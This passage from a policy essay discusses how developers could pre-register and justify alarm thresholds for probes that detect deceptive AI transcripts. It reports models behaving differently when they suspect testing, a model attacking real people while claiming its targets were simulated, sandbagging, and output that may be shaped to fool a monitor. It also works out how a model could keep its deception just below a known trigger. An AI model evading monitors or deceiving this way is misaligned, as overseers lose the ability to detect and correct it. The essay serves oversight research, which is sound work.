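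A developer can keep a secret set of transcripts known to be deceptive and register the lowest acceptable detection rate on it. Shire and Kim tried a similar check after an attack on the model update had suppressed detection of one category of harm. They missed the suppression when they checked AUROC and the false positive rate, but found it using a set of labelled harmful prompts.

### Models that suspect a test

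A cutoff that works in tests may fail in real use even when the model does not detect that it is being tested. Tehabsim and colleagues set MTK's cutoff at a 5% false positive rate on a curated set of instructions. On prompts from real users, that cutoff flagged between 11.6% and 27.2% of the harmless ones, depending on the model. Resetting the cutoff on real prompts brought the rate back to about 5%, but it lowered the average detection rate on Llama-2 from 97%, which had depended on the higher false positive rate, to 57%.

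Models that recognise tests make this worse. According to 凤凰网科技, Taylor and colleagues also found that models sometimes behave differently depending on whether anyone is monitoring them. In an audit of Claude Mythos 5.2, Anthropic checked whether the model's internal activity linked a suspicion of being tested to a concrete choice. It found such a link in 43% of transcripts, compared with 36% for Claude Opus 5.5. The blogger cheema (2026) complains in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that Anthropic gave little indication of how far the suspicion changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction.

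Suspicion can affect the scores themselves. Suppose a probe reacts to it, so that harmless transcripts score 0.3 higher in tests than in use. Calibrating on tests would then set the invented detector's cutoff at 2.626. In real use, the detector would catch 65% of deceptive transcripts instead of 75%. With the trigger unchanged, about 135 transcripts in 10,000 would have to be deceptive before the expected count reached 130, compared with 41 at the original cutoff. The developer could correct this by calibrating on transcripts from real use. Those may include some misconduct, but if only 10 in 100,000 are misaligned, the cutoff rises by just 0.003.

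Suspecting a test can also change what the model does, and recalibrating the cutoff cannot correct for that. Apollo Research (2026) warns that a model able both to deceive and to recognise tests could appear harmless until it is released. If the invented model deceived in 10 of 10,000 transcripts during testing but 50 of 10,000 in use, the test would have about a 1% chance of raising the alarm, even with a perfectly calibrated cutoff.

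More realistic tests should help. AISI has built a tool that simulates real working environments, and Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026), in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, measured how well models could tell tests from real use and how willing they were to sabotage safety research. A developer could register the same measurement. But as models get better at spotting tests, a registration that covers only tests will be less useful, so the developer should also commit to a threshold for transcripts from real use.

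The pre-registration should also rule out discarding flagged transcripts because the model thought the situation was a simulation, since that excuse is sometimes wrong. During an AISI test in July 2026, Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the task. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, reran the situation in simulation and found that the model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. They advise evaluators to count such behaviour as important evidence of misalignment even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation.

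### A completed registration

If its detector is a probe, the hypothetical developer could register a reference set of 100,000. Tong and colleagues' formula would then let the developer state with 95% confidence that the true false positive rate is below 1.06%.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Detector | Probe version 3, with its weights, training data and random seed attached; no retraining before the decision |
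| Reference set | 100,000 harmless transcripts written by people and earlier models; reviewers have checked the 200 highest-scoring ones |
| Transcripts to score | 1,000 drawn at random from each of ten kinds of task; no exclusions, even if the model suspects a test |
| Transcript score | Mean of all token scores except the last five |
| Cutoff | The score that 1% of the reference set exceeds when the new model reads it, which is 2.326 |
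| Trigger | More than 130 flags |
| Sample size | 10,000 transcripts |
| Stopping | One run, with no counts before the end; the developer reports any crash and restarts with the same transcripts |
| Detection check | The test is invalid if the probe flags fewer than 65% of 200 secret transcripts known to be deceptive |
| Response to an alarm | No release and no new internal uses until staff have read every flagged transcript, published how many were deceptive and added safeguards against the conduct they found |
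| Early access to scores | Two named engineers who have no say over the threshold or the release |
| After release | A separate threshold, calibrated on transcripts from real use and registered before monitoring begins |

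## What reasons should be published for a threshold?

The completed registration specifies the hypothetical developer's whole test, but it does not include the reasons for choosing a cutoff of 2.326 and a trigger of 130. A developer can register a loose threshold, such as a cutoff of 2.5 with the same trigger, as easily as a strict one.

A developer that publishes its reasons for a threshold also has to apply them again when it sets the threshold for its next model, or explain which of them it no longer accepts. If it publishes only the number, it can choose a different one for the next model without contradicting anything it has published.

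### What a rationale should contain

To justify a threshold, a developer should publish the base rate it assumes, the detector's measured error rates and their uncertainty, how bad a false alarm and a miss would each be, the kinds of misalignment the detector covers, and the evidence that would change the developer's mind.

The base rate is the hardest of these to know, but the developer can make its guess testable by publishing beforehand what share of flags it expects to be genuine. If 0.5% of transcripts are deceptive, about 27% of the invented detector's flags should prove genuine when staff read them. If only 10% do, the base rate is probably nearer 0.15%, and the developer would have reason to revise its guess.

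Error rates are uncertain partly because test sets are small. The probe that caught 7 of 37 false reports (19%) at its 1% setting could easily have a true detection rate anywhere from 10% to 34%.

The labels may be wrong too. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, argue that researchers lack examples they can confidently call strategic deception, which means trying to create a false belief in order to achieve something. A model told to play a dishonest character may only be following the fiction. Behaviour learned in training can also be hard to label. In one experiment, researchers trained a model to summarise loan applications, rewarding it for favouring certain nationalities and penalising it for mentioning nationality. It learned to describe the disfavoured applicants more critically. This could have been a plan to fool the monitor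 or just a habit, and Smith and colleagues think it is unclear whether a detector of strategic deception should flag it.

Such doubts can change what a detection rate means. If half of the deceptive test transcripts were role-play, and the hypothetical detector caught all of those, its 75% detection rate would mean it caught only half of the genuine deception. The rationale should therefore list the kinds of misconduct in the test set and give a detection rate for each.

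### The value judgement inside a cutoff

Developers can easily leave out how much weight they give to false alarms and to missed detections, because a threshold looks like a technical setting. But anyone who knows the base rate and the error rates can work out what relative weight would make a given threshold the right one.

Raising the cutoff slightly removes some false alarms (here, flags on harmless transcripts) and adds some misses. At the best cutoff the two effects balance, since otherwise the developer could do better by moving it. This gives the condition

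likelihood ratio = ((1 − base rate) / base rate) × (cost of a false alarm / cost of a miss),

where the likelihood ratio is how many times more common a score at the cutoff is among deceptive transcripts than among harmless ones. For the invented detector's two bell curves, the ratio at a cutoff of c is e^(3c − 4.5), or about 11.9 at 2.326. With a base rate of 0.5%, harmless transcripts outnumber deceptive ones by 199 to 1. The cutoff is therefore the best one only if a miss is as bad as 199 / 11.9, or about 17, false alarms. At 2.5 the likelihood ratio is 20.1, and a miss is as bad as only about 10.

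A developer that raises the cutoff from 2.326 to 2.5 is acting as if missing a deceptive transcript had become less serious. The change removes 38 false flags and three true ones, or about 13 false flags for each additional miss, so it is an improvement only if a miss is less bad than 13 false flags. If a researcher needs ten minutes to read a flagged transcript, the developer has to argue that catching a deceptive one isn't worth a little over two hours of work, which critics can dispute without knowing anything about probes.

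The developer could instead defend the move by revising the base rate. If it still treats a miss as being as bad as 17 false alarms but assumes a base rate of 0.3%, the best cutoff is 2.5. Few outsiders could show that 0.3% was wrong, so the developer has to state its base rate before it sees the scores. The base rate also affects the implied number of false alarms per miss far more than the detection rate does. If deceptive transcripts scored 0.3 lower than the developer thought, the original cutoff would catch 65% of them instead of 75%, but that number would fall only from 17 to 14. At the base rate of 10 in 100,000 suggested earlier for ordinary use, the original cutoff implies that a miss is as bad as about 840 false alarms.

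The same reasoning applies to the trigger, where a false alarm means holding back a harmless model and a miss means releasing a deceptive one. Suppose one new model in ten resembles the invented one, with 50 deceptive transcripts in 10,000, and the other nine are harmless. A trigger of 130 is then the best choice only if a needless delay is six to nine times as bad as releasing the deceptive model. Few developers would publicly say that it is. The three-deviation rule mainly guards against false alarms. A developer that considered the release ten times worse than the delay would set the trigger at 117. This would raise the chance of catching the deceptive model from 75% to 97%, and the share of harmless models that set off the alarm from 0.1–0.2% to about 4%.

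One assumption behind these calculations is that the likelihood ratio rises steadily with the score. If it does, the condition picks out a single best cutoff, as *Parametric ROC Analysis and Optimal Cutoff Selection* (2026) explains. A real probe may not meet this assumption. If the probe reacts most strongly to harmless fiction about fraud, the highest scores could be less suspicious than those just below them, and more than one cutoff could satisfy the equation.

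The simple formula also gives correct decisions a value of zero, whereas the fuller version in *Maximal benefits and possible detrimental effects of binary decision aids* (2020) assigns a value to all four outcomes. If reading a true flag takes as long as reading a false one, a miss has to be about 18 times as bad as a false alarm to justify a threshold of 2.326. The formula also counts every miss as equally serious, although a false report about deleted emails matters much less than sabotage of a safety test.

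The largest assumption is that the developer chose the cutoff to minimise total cost. Many probably choose a 1% false positive rate because it is a round number. In that case, the implied ratio shows only what a developer would have to believe for the cutoff to be right. It is still useful, because a developer that rejects the figure of 17 has to give another or admit that it never weighed the costs.

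There is no neutral way to set these costs. *Decision Making with Machine Learning and ROC Curves* (2019) calls the choice "subjective" and notes that people therefore often plot the detection rate against the false positive rate at every cutoff. The curve's slope at each cutoff is the likelihood ratio. If a developer publishes this curve along with its chosen cutoff, readers with other values can work out which cutoff they would have chosen.

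### From "Declare and Justify" to reporting standards

In *Declare and Justify* (2024), Barnett and Thiergart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute argue that regulators should make developers publish the assumptions behind their tests and justify them to outside experts. A test that finds no dangerous ability is reassuring only if the evaluators have considered every route to harm, chosen tasks that any dangerous model could do, and brought out the model's full abilities. If the experts find the reasons for such assumptions inadequate, Barnett and Thiergart want development to stop.

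This rule is so strict that applying it literally would probably halt much of the work on frontier models. Barnett and Thiergart themselves think nobody can currently justify several of the assumptions for models that cause harm on their own initiative, since such a model may notice routes to harm that people miss, or underperform on purpose.

These assumptions concern capability tests, but each has a close equivalent for a misalignment detector. The developer assumes that it has thought of the relevant kinds of misconduct, that its labelled examples resemble what a misaligned model would do, and that the model is not evading the detector.

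Later proposals involve disclosure without the threat of a halt. In *STREAM (ChemBio)*, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) set out 28 criteria for reporting tests of chemical and biological knowledge. For full credit, a developer must state which scores would indicate a dangerous ability or rule one out, explain why, and say whether it chose those scores before or after the test. It must also describe the results that would have changed its overall conclusion, and say whether it had registered them publicly or with a credible third party.

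Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, applied the standard to the reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. None of the three stated concretely what would have changed its conclusion. Anthropic came fairly close by publishing a threshold for each test, but it did not explain how the results would combine into a higher risk rating. Reed and colleagues accept that developers may prefer to judge the evidence as a whole. They suggest publishing an *indicative* set of results that would signal much higher risk, which the developer could later reinterpret. This would leave more room than a firm trigger does to relax the threshold after seeing the results, but the developer would at least have to explain why it did so.

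More recent evidence covers many more tests but is less informative about thresholds. Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Cards*, gathered public results for 635 benchmarks and found that the typical benchmark had only 10.7% of the documentation they were looking for. None had a link to a pre-registration, but this is weak evidence because they had invented the field for the link themselves and hardly anyone had had a chance to fill it in.

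### How well developers justify their thresholds

The most detailed assessment of safety frameworks comes from SaferAI, which rates AI companies' risk management. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored twelve developers on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18%, with Anthropic highest at 34% and Cohere lowest at 8%. Of the four areas assessed, developers were weakest in risk analysis, which includes thresholds. A developer that copied the best practice of every competitor would score 51% overall but only 28% in risk analysis.

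The low scores reflect missing reasons as well as missing numbers. No developer stated the risk it would accept as a probability combined with a severity. For example, OpenAI calls a harm severe if it kills or gravely injures people in the thousands, or if the economic damage reaches hundreds of billions of dollars, but does not say what probability of such harm it would find unacceptable. No developer explained in advance why its thresholds and safeguards together would keep risk within its limits. Google DeepMind exempts its misalignment thresholds from such limits because they are "exploratory and intended for illustration only".

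If a company changes a threshold without giving reasons, outsiders cannot tell whether it corrected a mistake or weakened its commitment. xAI's draft framework contained specific capability thresholds, and its Grok 4 model, released in July 2025, exceeded the ones for cyberattacks. The final framework, published in August, left the thresholds out. One version of Google DeepMind's framework gave a doubling of the 2020–2024 pace as an example of AI "substantially accelerating" AI research, but the next version referred only to historical rates. Either company may have found that its figures were badly chosen. Stelling and colleagues found no clear justification for such changes.

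Their scores show only whether a framework contains a commitment, not whether the commitment is any good, so a developer could score well with a threshold far too high to catch anything. SaferAI had also helped write G42's framework, which came third. Anthropic's scores are for version 2.2 of its policy, which predates the 2026 rewrite.

Experts broadly agree that developers should justify their thresholds, but not on how. In *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems*, Schuett, Choi and colleagues (2025) asked 166 experts in autumn 2024 to rate statements from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree). The average rating was 1.42 for the statement that thresholds should be justified and 1.54 for the statement that conflicts of interest can affect them. Support for specific methods of justifying limits on risk was much weaker, averaging 0.63 for expert opinion, 0.61 for limits borrowed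 from other industries, and 0.59 for weighing costs against benefits. The survey did not ask about detectors, but its results support publishing the implied cost ratio, because people who disagree about the right method can still argue about whether a miss is as bad as 17 false alarms.

### How much to keep secret

Publishing everything has risks. AI developers train models on large amounts of public text, so a model could learn how its detector works and how to avoid it. People who want to misuse a model could learn the same things. Reed and colleagues discuss similar worries about dangerous-capability tests, where developers may withhold questions to keep them out of training data and withhold methods that might help attackers.

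The cutoff is among the least sensitive details of a detector. Knowing that it is 2.326 does not help a model that cannot compute its own score. The probe's weights, its labelled examples, or a list of the kinds of deception it usually misses would help much more.

The trigger is a harder case because a model could use it to keep its misconduct rare enough that an alarm would be unlikely. If the model deceived in 30 of 10,000 transcripts instead of 50, the chance of an alarm would fall from 75% to about 21%. It could know that deceiving less often is safer without knowing the exact trigger, but with the trigger it could work out how much deception it could get away with.

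Publishing the reasons but withholding the threshold gives little protection against evasion. If the reasons include a base rate of 0.5%, a cost ratio of 17 and the detector's error curves, a reader can calculate that the threshold is about 2.32. If the developer replaces those figures with words such as "rare" and "serious", the threshold stays secret, but nobody can check whether it follows from the reasons. Reasons that frankly describe the detector's weaknesses could also help an evader more than the threshold would.

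Disclosure to an external auditor protects the details better. McCaslin and colleagues recommend that developers give sensitive information to an independent body, such as a government AI safety institute, and include that body's statement in the public report. Barnett and Thiergart also make an exception where publication would be unsafe, but still want experts to assess the assumptions. However, the public has to trust the auditor. An auditor can confirm that a detection rate is accurate, but has no special authority to decide how many false alarms are worth accepting to avoid one missed deception.

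The best arrangement is therefore probably a mixture, in which the developer publishes the value judgements and overall error rates and shows the auditor whatever would help someone evade the detector. For the invented developer, it might look like this:

| Part of the rationale | Entry | Who sees it |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 0.5% of test transcripts, judging from earlier models | Everyone |
| Error rates | False positive rate of 1%; detection rate of 75%, measured on 200 transcripts, so probably between 69% and 80% | Everyone |
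| Costs | A miss is as bad as 17 false flags; a separate figure for the trigger compares a needless delay with a bad release | Everyone |
| Kinds of misalignment covered | False reports and concealed actions, but not deliberate underperformance | Everyone |
| Detection rate for each kind | Separate figures, with examples the probe missed | Auditor |
| Evidence that would change the threshold | Fewer than 10% of flags prove genuine, or the probe fails its detection check | Everyone |
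| Detector and labelled examples | Weights, training data and secret test transcripts | Auditor |

The developer could also register the trigger under seal, sharing it only with the auditor until the test is over. After the release decision, there is little reason to keep the trigger secret unless the developer plans to use it again.

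## When should a registered threshold be allowed to change?

A developer will sometimes have a good reason to change a registered threshold. For example, a harmless new model may set off the alarm because all its transcripts score slightly higher. But a developer whose model was deceptive would ask for the same change.

### The case for flexibility

Some of the best arguments for flexible thresholds come from Anthropic, which had tried rigid ones. Explaining its February 2026 rewrite, the company said preset capability levels were far more ambiguous than it had expected. Its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but passing them did not show that the risk was high. A large laboratory trial did not settle the question, and such studies take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish.

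Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, explains it more fully in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (Karnofsky, 2026). He helped METR develop the idea of these policies in 2023, and now thinks it was a mistake to imagine a single line separating safe models from dangerous ones. Anthropic added safeguards as a precaution in May 2025, and nine months later it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high.

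Karnofsky's other main argument is that the old policy created bad incentives. If Anthropic had declared that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds, it would have had to pause or slow down on its own, possibly for years and, in his view, with little benefit to the public. He describes "an enormous amount of pressure" to find that models lacked the relevant abilities or that safeguards were on track. He does not think Anthropic made unreasonable decisions, but a company has a reason never to declare a threshold crossed if doing so would set it back this much. He also warns that staff who find a requirement unreasonable may follow its wording but neglect its purpose.

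Karnofsky is defending his own work, but his account of the pressure is credible because it is unflattering to his employer. It also supports the other side, since a company under such pressure is a poor judge of whether its own threshold needs loosening.

Karnofsky's argument applies only partly to a misalignment detector. Seeing that 137 flags exceed a trigger of 130 takes no judgement, so the pressure would be to move the threshold itself. The strength of that pressure depends on what the alarm requires. If a researcher needs ten minutes per transcript, reading 137 flags takes about 23 hours. A developer facing a few days of reading has much less reason to move a threshold than one facing a pause of several years. The argument is therefore mainly a reason not to attach a ruinous response to an uncertain signal. A developer could register a first response that takes little work, and let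 harsher measures depend on what the readers find, without making the threshold any more flexible.

Anthropic instead dropped the promise to pause. Karnofsky expects this to make its Risk Reports more honest, because admitting a high risk no longer commits the company to a pause. Williams and Freund partly agree in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, written for GovAI, an AI policy research organisation. They say Anthropic could have kept the promise and paused, kept it and used an escape clause when the time came, or dropped it openly. They prefer dropping it openly, because relying on the escape clause would have tempted the company to argue that its models added little risk.

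They also see that Anthropic gave up a promise whose breach would have drawn public scrutiny and perhaps the attention of regulators. A report that calls the risk unacceptable but still justifies the release will not provoke the same reaction. Anthropic also still sets its own goals and judges its own progress.

### Why a pending result raises the bar

Karnofsky wants people to judge each revision on its merits, without presuming that loosening a commitment is bad. In the comments on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, one critic objected that a company has not committed to anything if it can change the commitment at any time. Karnofsky answers this kind of objection by saying that the policy was hard to change. He first pushed for the new version a year before it appeared. He thinks revisions should involve some friction, though less than this one did.

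The merits of changing a threshold are hardest to judge when a result is pending. Commenting on Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report, Mowshowitz accepts that companies should be able to loosen rules on good evidence, since otherwise they could never risk adopting strict ones. But he thinks the bar should be much higher when a pending event prompts the change, because companies rushing towards a release will rationalise. He wants them to accept some real losses to honour a threshold, even one they have come to think is dumb.

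Karnofsky and Mowshowitz disagree about a great deal, but less about when to revise Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy. Karnofsky argued against waiting until the "last possible moment", partly because that would send a worse signal to other companies. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic broke promises that people had relied on, but in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (Mowshowitz, 2026), he writes that ending those promises openly and early was better than silently changing the policy just before a release.

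For the invented detector, a higher bar would mean requiring evidence other than the number of flags. The model with 50 deceptive transcripts produces about 137 flags, and a harmless model whose scores have shifted by 0.13 produces about 140, which is too close to distinguish them. People can distinguish them by reading the flagged transcripts, because about 37 of the deceptive model's are deceptive and none of the harmless model's are. A developer that believes its alarm is false can therefore show this by carrying out the response it registered, as long as its readers can recognise deception, and it has no good case for a new threshold until it has done so.

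### Changes planned in advance

A developer can avoid many disputes by registering possible changes along with the threshold. Medical researchers do this in adaptive trials, where they look at the data partway through and may then enrol more patients or drop one of two doses, for example. FDA's *E20 Adaptive Designs for Clinical Trials* (2025), a draft guideline that regulators and drug companies from several regions wrote together, covers only changes planned before the trial began. Researchers must state when they will look at the data, what they might change, the rule they expect to follow and how the final analysis will account for any change. If they enlarge a trial because of the effect seen so far and then analyse it in the usual way, the chance of a false positive can more than double.

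The invented detector shows why the developer has to register the rule in advance. Suppose the alarm sounds and the developer scores another 10,000 transcripts. If the new batch replaces the old one, the model with 50 deceptive transcripts per batch is caught only if it sets off the alarm twice, which has a probability of 0.75², or 56%. The developer could instead register a rule that adds the batches together and confirms the alarm if the total exceeds 242 flags, which is three standard deviations above the 200 expected from a harmless model. This rule would still catch the deceptive model about 75% of the time, and the second batch would clear roughly four in five of the harmless models that had set off the alarm by chance. It would not clear a harmless model with shifted scores, because the new batch would be shifted too.

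The draft guideline also limits who may see interim results. An independent committee reviews them and recommends changes, while the company running the trial normally does not see them. If the company gets access, it should record who saw what. Even a change can reveal a result, since anyone who knows the rule and the new number of patients may be able to work out how well the drug is doing. The invented developer has the same problem, because everyone could infer from an order for a second batch that the first had exceeded 130. It could avoid this by collecting both batches at the start and letting only the two engineers with early access know whether they had opened the second.

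Researchers can depart from some stopping rules more freely than others. The guideline generally recommends non-binding rules for stopping a trial that looks hopeless. If the analysis never relied on stopping, continuing the trial does not raise the chance of approving a useless drug. Rules for declaring early success have to control that chance, so researchers have much less freedom to depart from them. A misalignment alarm needs the opposite asymmetry, with the developer free to investigate at 120 flags but not to ignore 137.

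This planning takes work. *EU pharmaceutical groups suggest fixes to ICH E20 guideline* (Eglovitch, 2026) reports complaints from drug companies and European industry groups that justifying an adaptive trial seemed to take more effort than justifying an ordinary one.

The FDA uses a second system for AI-based medical software. A manufacturer normally needs new authorisation for any change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness, which is a burden for software that improves through retraining. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) explains how a manufacturer can get a set of future changes authorised along with the product by submitting a plan that describes the changes, how they will be made and tested, and their benefits and risks.

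Under the December 2024 version of the FDA's guidance, the manufacturer has to set the standards for each change before making it. The changes should be few, specific and testable, and should maintain or improve safety or effectiveness. If a retrained program misses its standard, the manufacturer has departed from the plan and will probably need a new authorisation to use the program. Selling a product that departs from its plan can lead to seizure or a court order. Changing the plan itself generally requires a new review, for which the FDA recommends submitting a summary of the changes and, where practicable, a marked-up copy of the plan.

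This distinction between changing the product and changing the plan is useful for detectors. Retraining a probe resembles a software update, whereas loosening a trigger resembles lowering the standard that the update has to meet. The invented developer could register a plan like this:

| Change | Condition |
|---|---|
| Retrain the probe between models | At a 1% false positive rate, the new probe flags at least as many of the 200 secret deceptive transcripts as the old one |
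| Add transcripts to the reference set | Reviewers have read the 200 highest-scoring ones, and the model under test wrote none of them |
| Reset the cutoff for a new model | Only by the registered rule, as the score that 1% of the reference set exceeds |
| Raise the trigger, exclude a kind of task or weaken any condition above | Outside the plan, so the developer has to propose an amendment |

The condition for retraining is stricter than the developer's detection check, which only requires a probe to catch at least 65% of deceptive transcripts. That check alone would let the developer replace a probe that catches 75% with one that catches 66%. But a new probe that is as good as the old one would fail the stricter condition nearly half the time by chance. The developer would be tempted to keep retraining until a probe passed, so it should have to report every attempt.

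The analogy is weakest on enforcement. A medical manufacturer submits its plan to an agency that can reject it and punish departures from it, but no outside body has that power over the hypothetical developer.

### Rules for unplanned changes

No plan will cover everything, so the developer also needs rules for amending it. The most basic rule is that a change applies only to later scoring. If the developer sees 137 flags and then raises the cutoff to 2.5, the alarm still counts for this model. The drawback is that the developer has to act on a bad threshold once. For the harmless model with shifted scores, that means reading about 140 transcripts and delaying the release by a few days.

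A developer could abuse this rule by drawing a new batch from the same model and calling it later scoring. With a cutoff of 2.5 and a trigger of 130, that batch would almost never raise the alarm. The rule therefore has to apply to later models and count a lightly retrained version as the same model. Even then, the developer knows roughly what the next model is likely to score and can choose a new threshold to suit it.

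Reporting results under both the old and the new threshold makes such a choice visible. The developer already has the scores, so it can easily publish that the old threshold gives 137 flags and an alarm, while the new one gives 96 flags and no alarm. The draft guideline on adaptive trials has a similar requirement. If a company stops a trial early because the drug works, it should report both the interim results and the results that include any data collected afterwards.

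Having to explain changes may discourage bad ones. Karnofsky recalls that after Anthropic published a report on its safeguards in 2025, staff who were considering a change often pointed out that they would have to explain it in the next update. He thinks this left staff some flexibility but discouraged changes that increased risk.

Double reporting is harder when the detector changes, because the developer has to keep the old one running. An old probe may not work on a new model, because it needs one weight per activation and the new model may have a different number of activations. The developer can then run both detectors on an older model that is compatible with both, but this does not show what the old detector would have found in the new model.

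A developer could also loosen the threshold in small steps. Raising the cutoff by 0.035 at each of five releases would take it from 2.326 to about 2.5. Each step would remove fewer than ten flags from the invented count, but together they would disable the alarm. To expose this, the developer should also report the result under the original threshold. US law has a similar safeguard for medical devices. When a manufacturer seeks clearance for a new device because it resembles an existing one, the FDA compares the new device with the version of the existing one that it reviewed, before any changes made under that device's plan.

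Another rule lets the developer tighten a threshold freely but requires outside consent to loosen it. This puts the burden on the changes that benefit the developer most, but someone has to decide which changes those are. Lowering the cutoff to 2.2 looks like tightening, because the detector flags more transcripts. But if the developer also resets the trigger by the three-deviation rule, the trigger rises to 174, and the chance of catching the model with 50 deceptive transcripts falls from 75% to about 60%. Raising the cutoff to 2.5 looks like loosening, yet it improves the alarm if the trigger drops to 86. Consent should therefore be required for any change that makes an alarm less likely for a deceptive model.

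The rule also discourages strict thresholds. A developer that can't easily reverse a change will hesitate to tighten its threshold, and has a reason to register a loose one to begin with. Allowing temporary tightening, with an end date fixed in advance, would reduce the hesitation but not the incentive to start loose. A developer acting in bad faith could also tighten the threshold to 110, at which about one harmless model in seven would set off the alarm, and then cite the false alarms as evidence that the whole system needed loosening.

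A waiting period between proposing a change and putting it into effect gives outsiders time to object. If loosening a threshold takes 60 days, it is also a much slower way to deal with an alarm than spending 23 hours reading the flags. Anthropic debated its 2026 policy rewrite internally for a long time but announced the new policy on the day it took effect, so outsiders who had not seen previews could object only afterwards.

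Waiting to correct a wrong threshold can cause repeated false alarms. A developer that ran its test weekly on a harmless model with shifted scores could expect about seven in 60 days. The developer could also avoid the delay by proposing a looser threshold two months before every test and withdrawing the proposal whenever the scores turned out to be low. To prevent this, the developer should have to confirm or withdraw each proposal before scoring begins.

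An emergency may leave no time to investigate an alarm before release. Suppose attackers are exploiting a flaw in a released model, and the corrected version sets off the alarm because an update has raised every harmless score by 0.3. The developer might reasonably release the correction at once, even with about 214 flags unread. An emergency exception could suspend the alarm for 14 days, after which the old threshold would return automatically unless an outside body agreed to an extension. Reading 214 flags takes about 36 hours, so two weeks is enough to find out whether the alarm was false. The drawback is that the public uses a possibly deceptive model in the meantime.

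The main danger is that the definition of an emergency will expand. Williams and Freund recount that Anthropic's original policy allowed it to loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version also allowed this if a competitor had crossed a threshold, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards. Competition of that kind could last for years, so an exception based on it might never end.

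Publicity alone may not prevent this. METR's early proposal for safety policies would have required a company using its escape clause to tell its employees, its board and the government that its work was no longer safe. Karnofsky now expects such an announcement would cause little concern, and that other developers would learn they could scrap inconvenient commitments without consequences. A fixed end date can work even if nobody is alarmed, but only if the developer can withdraw the model. If the developer has published the model's weights, other people will still have copies after the 14 days.

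## Who should set the threshold, if not the developer?

If a developer needs outside consent to loosen its threshold, whoever gives that consent could also set the initial threshold. In the four main arrangements, the developer proposes a threshold for an outsider to approve, an auditor sets it, companies agree on an industry standard, or a regulator imposes one.

### Knowledge, costs and capture

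The developer knows most about its detector, including which kinds of harmless text set it off. But the developer also bears most of the burden of false alarms and little of the harm from a deceptive model, so it has a reason to choose a threshold that raises fewer alarms than the public would want.

The developer and the public could prefer very different cutoffs. The hypothetical developer's cutoff of 2.326 is best if a miss is as bad as 17 false flags. If the public thought a miss was as bad as 100 false flags, the best cutoff would be about 1.73. The detector would then catch 90% of deceptive transcripts instead of 75%, but it would produce about 460 flags, and the developer's staff would need 77 hours to read them instead of 23.

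Letting an outsider decide solves this problem only if they know enough to set the threshold and stay independent of the developer. Overseers are "captured" when they come to serve the companies they oversee, and each arrangement can lead to capture in a different way.

| Arrangement | Who has the knowledge | Who bears the cost of error | How it could be captured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer proposes, outsider approves | The developer; the outsider sees mainly what the developer submits | The developer pays for false alarms and the public for misses; the approver risks its reputation | The developer submits only favourable analyses, or more detail than anyone can check |
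| Auditor sets the line | The auditor, if it has tested several companies' detectors | A strict auditor may lose the client; a lenient one pays only if someone discovers a miss | The developer hires the most lenient auditor |
| Industry standard | Engineers from many companies | Every member saves money if the standard is loose; the public pays for misses | The largest companies write the standard around their own detectors |
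| Regulator | Officials usually know least, but can demand information | Critics blame officials more for a disaster than for a delay | Companies lobby, supply the expertise and hire former officials |

An industry standard keeps a company with a strict threshold from losing business to competitors with looser ones. But the companies that write the standard also have to follow it, so those least willing to accept a strict threshold can hold out for a looser one.

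A regulator can force companies to comply, which also makes it the most valuable target for lobbying. OpenAI published a proposal for federal AI law in June 2026, the same week its chief executive, Sam Altman, met congressional leaders (Institute for Security and Technology, 2026). This is ordinary politics, and the proposal may be a good one, but it shows how early companies get involved in writing the rules. Outsiders can object to a bad rule only if they can read it, and *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the US government has not published its rules for the most advanced models.

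### How bank supervisors fixed the alarm

Banking is the closest precedent, because banks build their own risk models but do not set the alarm threshold. A bank that trades shares, bonds and currencies must hold capital, which is shareholders' money that can absorb losses. The Basel Committee, a group of central banks and supervisors that writes international banking rules, lets banks calculate part of this requirement with their own models. Each day the model estimates the bank's value-at-risk, a loss it should exceed on only one trading day in a hundred.

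The test of these models comes from the Basel Committee's *Supervisory framework for the use of "backtesting"* (1996). Supervisors count the days in the past 250 on which the bank lost more than its model predicted. They call these days exceptions, and a sound model should produce 2.5 of them on average. The number of exceptions puts the bank in one of three zones:

| Zone | Exceptions in 250 days | Chance if the model is sound (covers 99% of days) | Chance if it covers 98% | Chance if it covers 97% | Capital multiplier today |
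|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Green | 0 to 4 | 89.2% | 43.9% | 12.8% | 1.50 |
| Yellow | 5 to 9 | 10.8% | 53.1% | 65.1% | 1.70 to 1.92 |
| Red | 10 or more | 0.03% | 3.0% | 22.1% | 2.00 |

Under the binomial distribution, the chance that a sound model has exactly k exceptions is C(250, k) × 0.01^k × 0.99^(250−k). Adding this up for k from 5 to 9 gives a 10.8% chance that a sound model falls in the yellow zone.

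The Committee rejected a single threshold because none would work well. An alarm at five exceptions would wrongly flag one sound model in nine, while an alarm at ten would miss 78% of the models that cover only 97% of days. In the yellow zone, the supervisor therefore presumes that the bank should hold more capital, and the bank has to show that its model is sound. In the red zone, the capital increase is automatic except in extraordinary circumstances, such as a sudden change in the markets.

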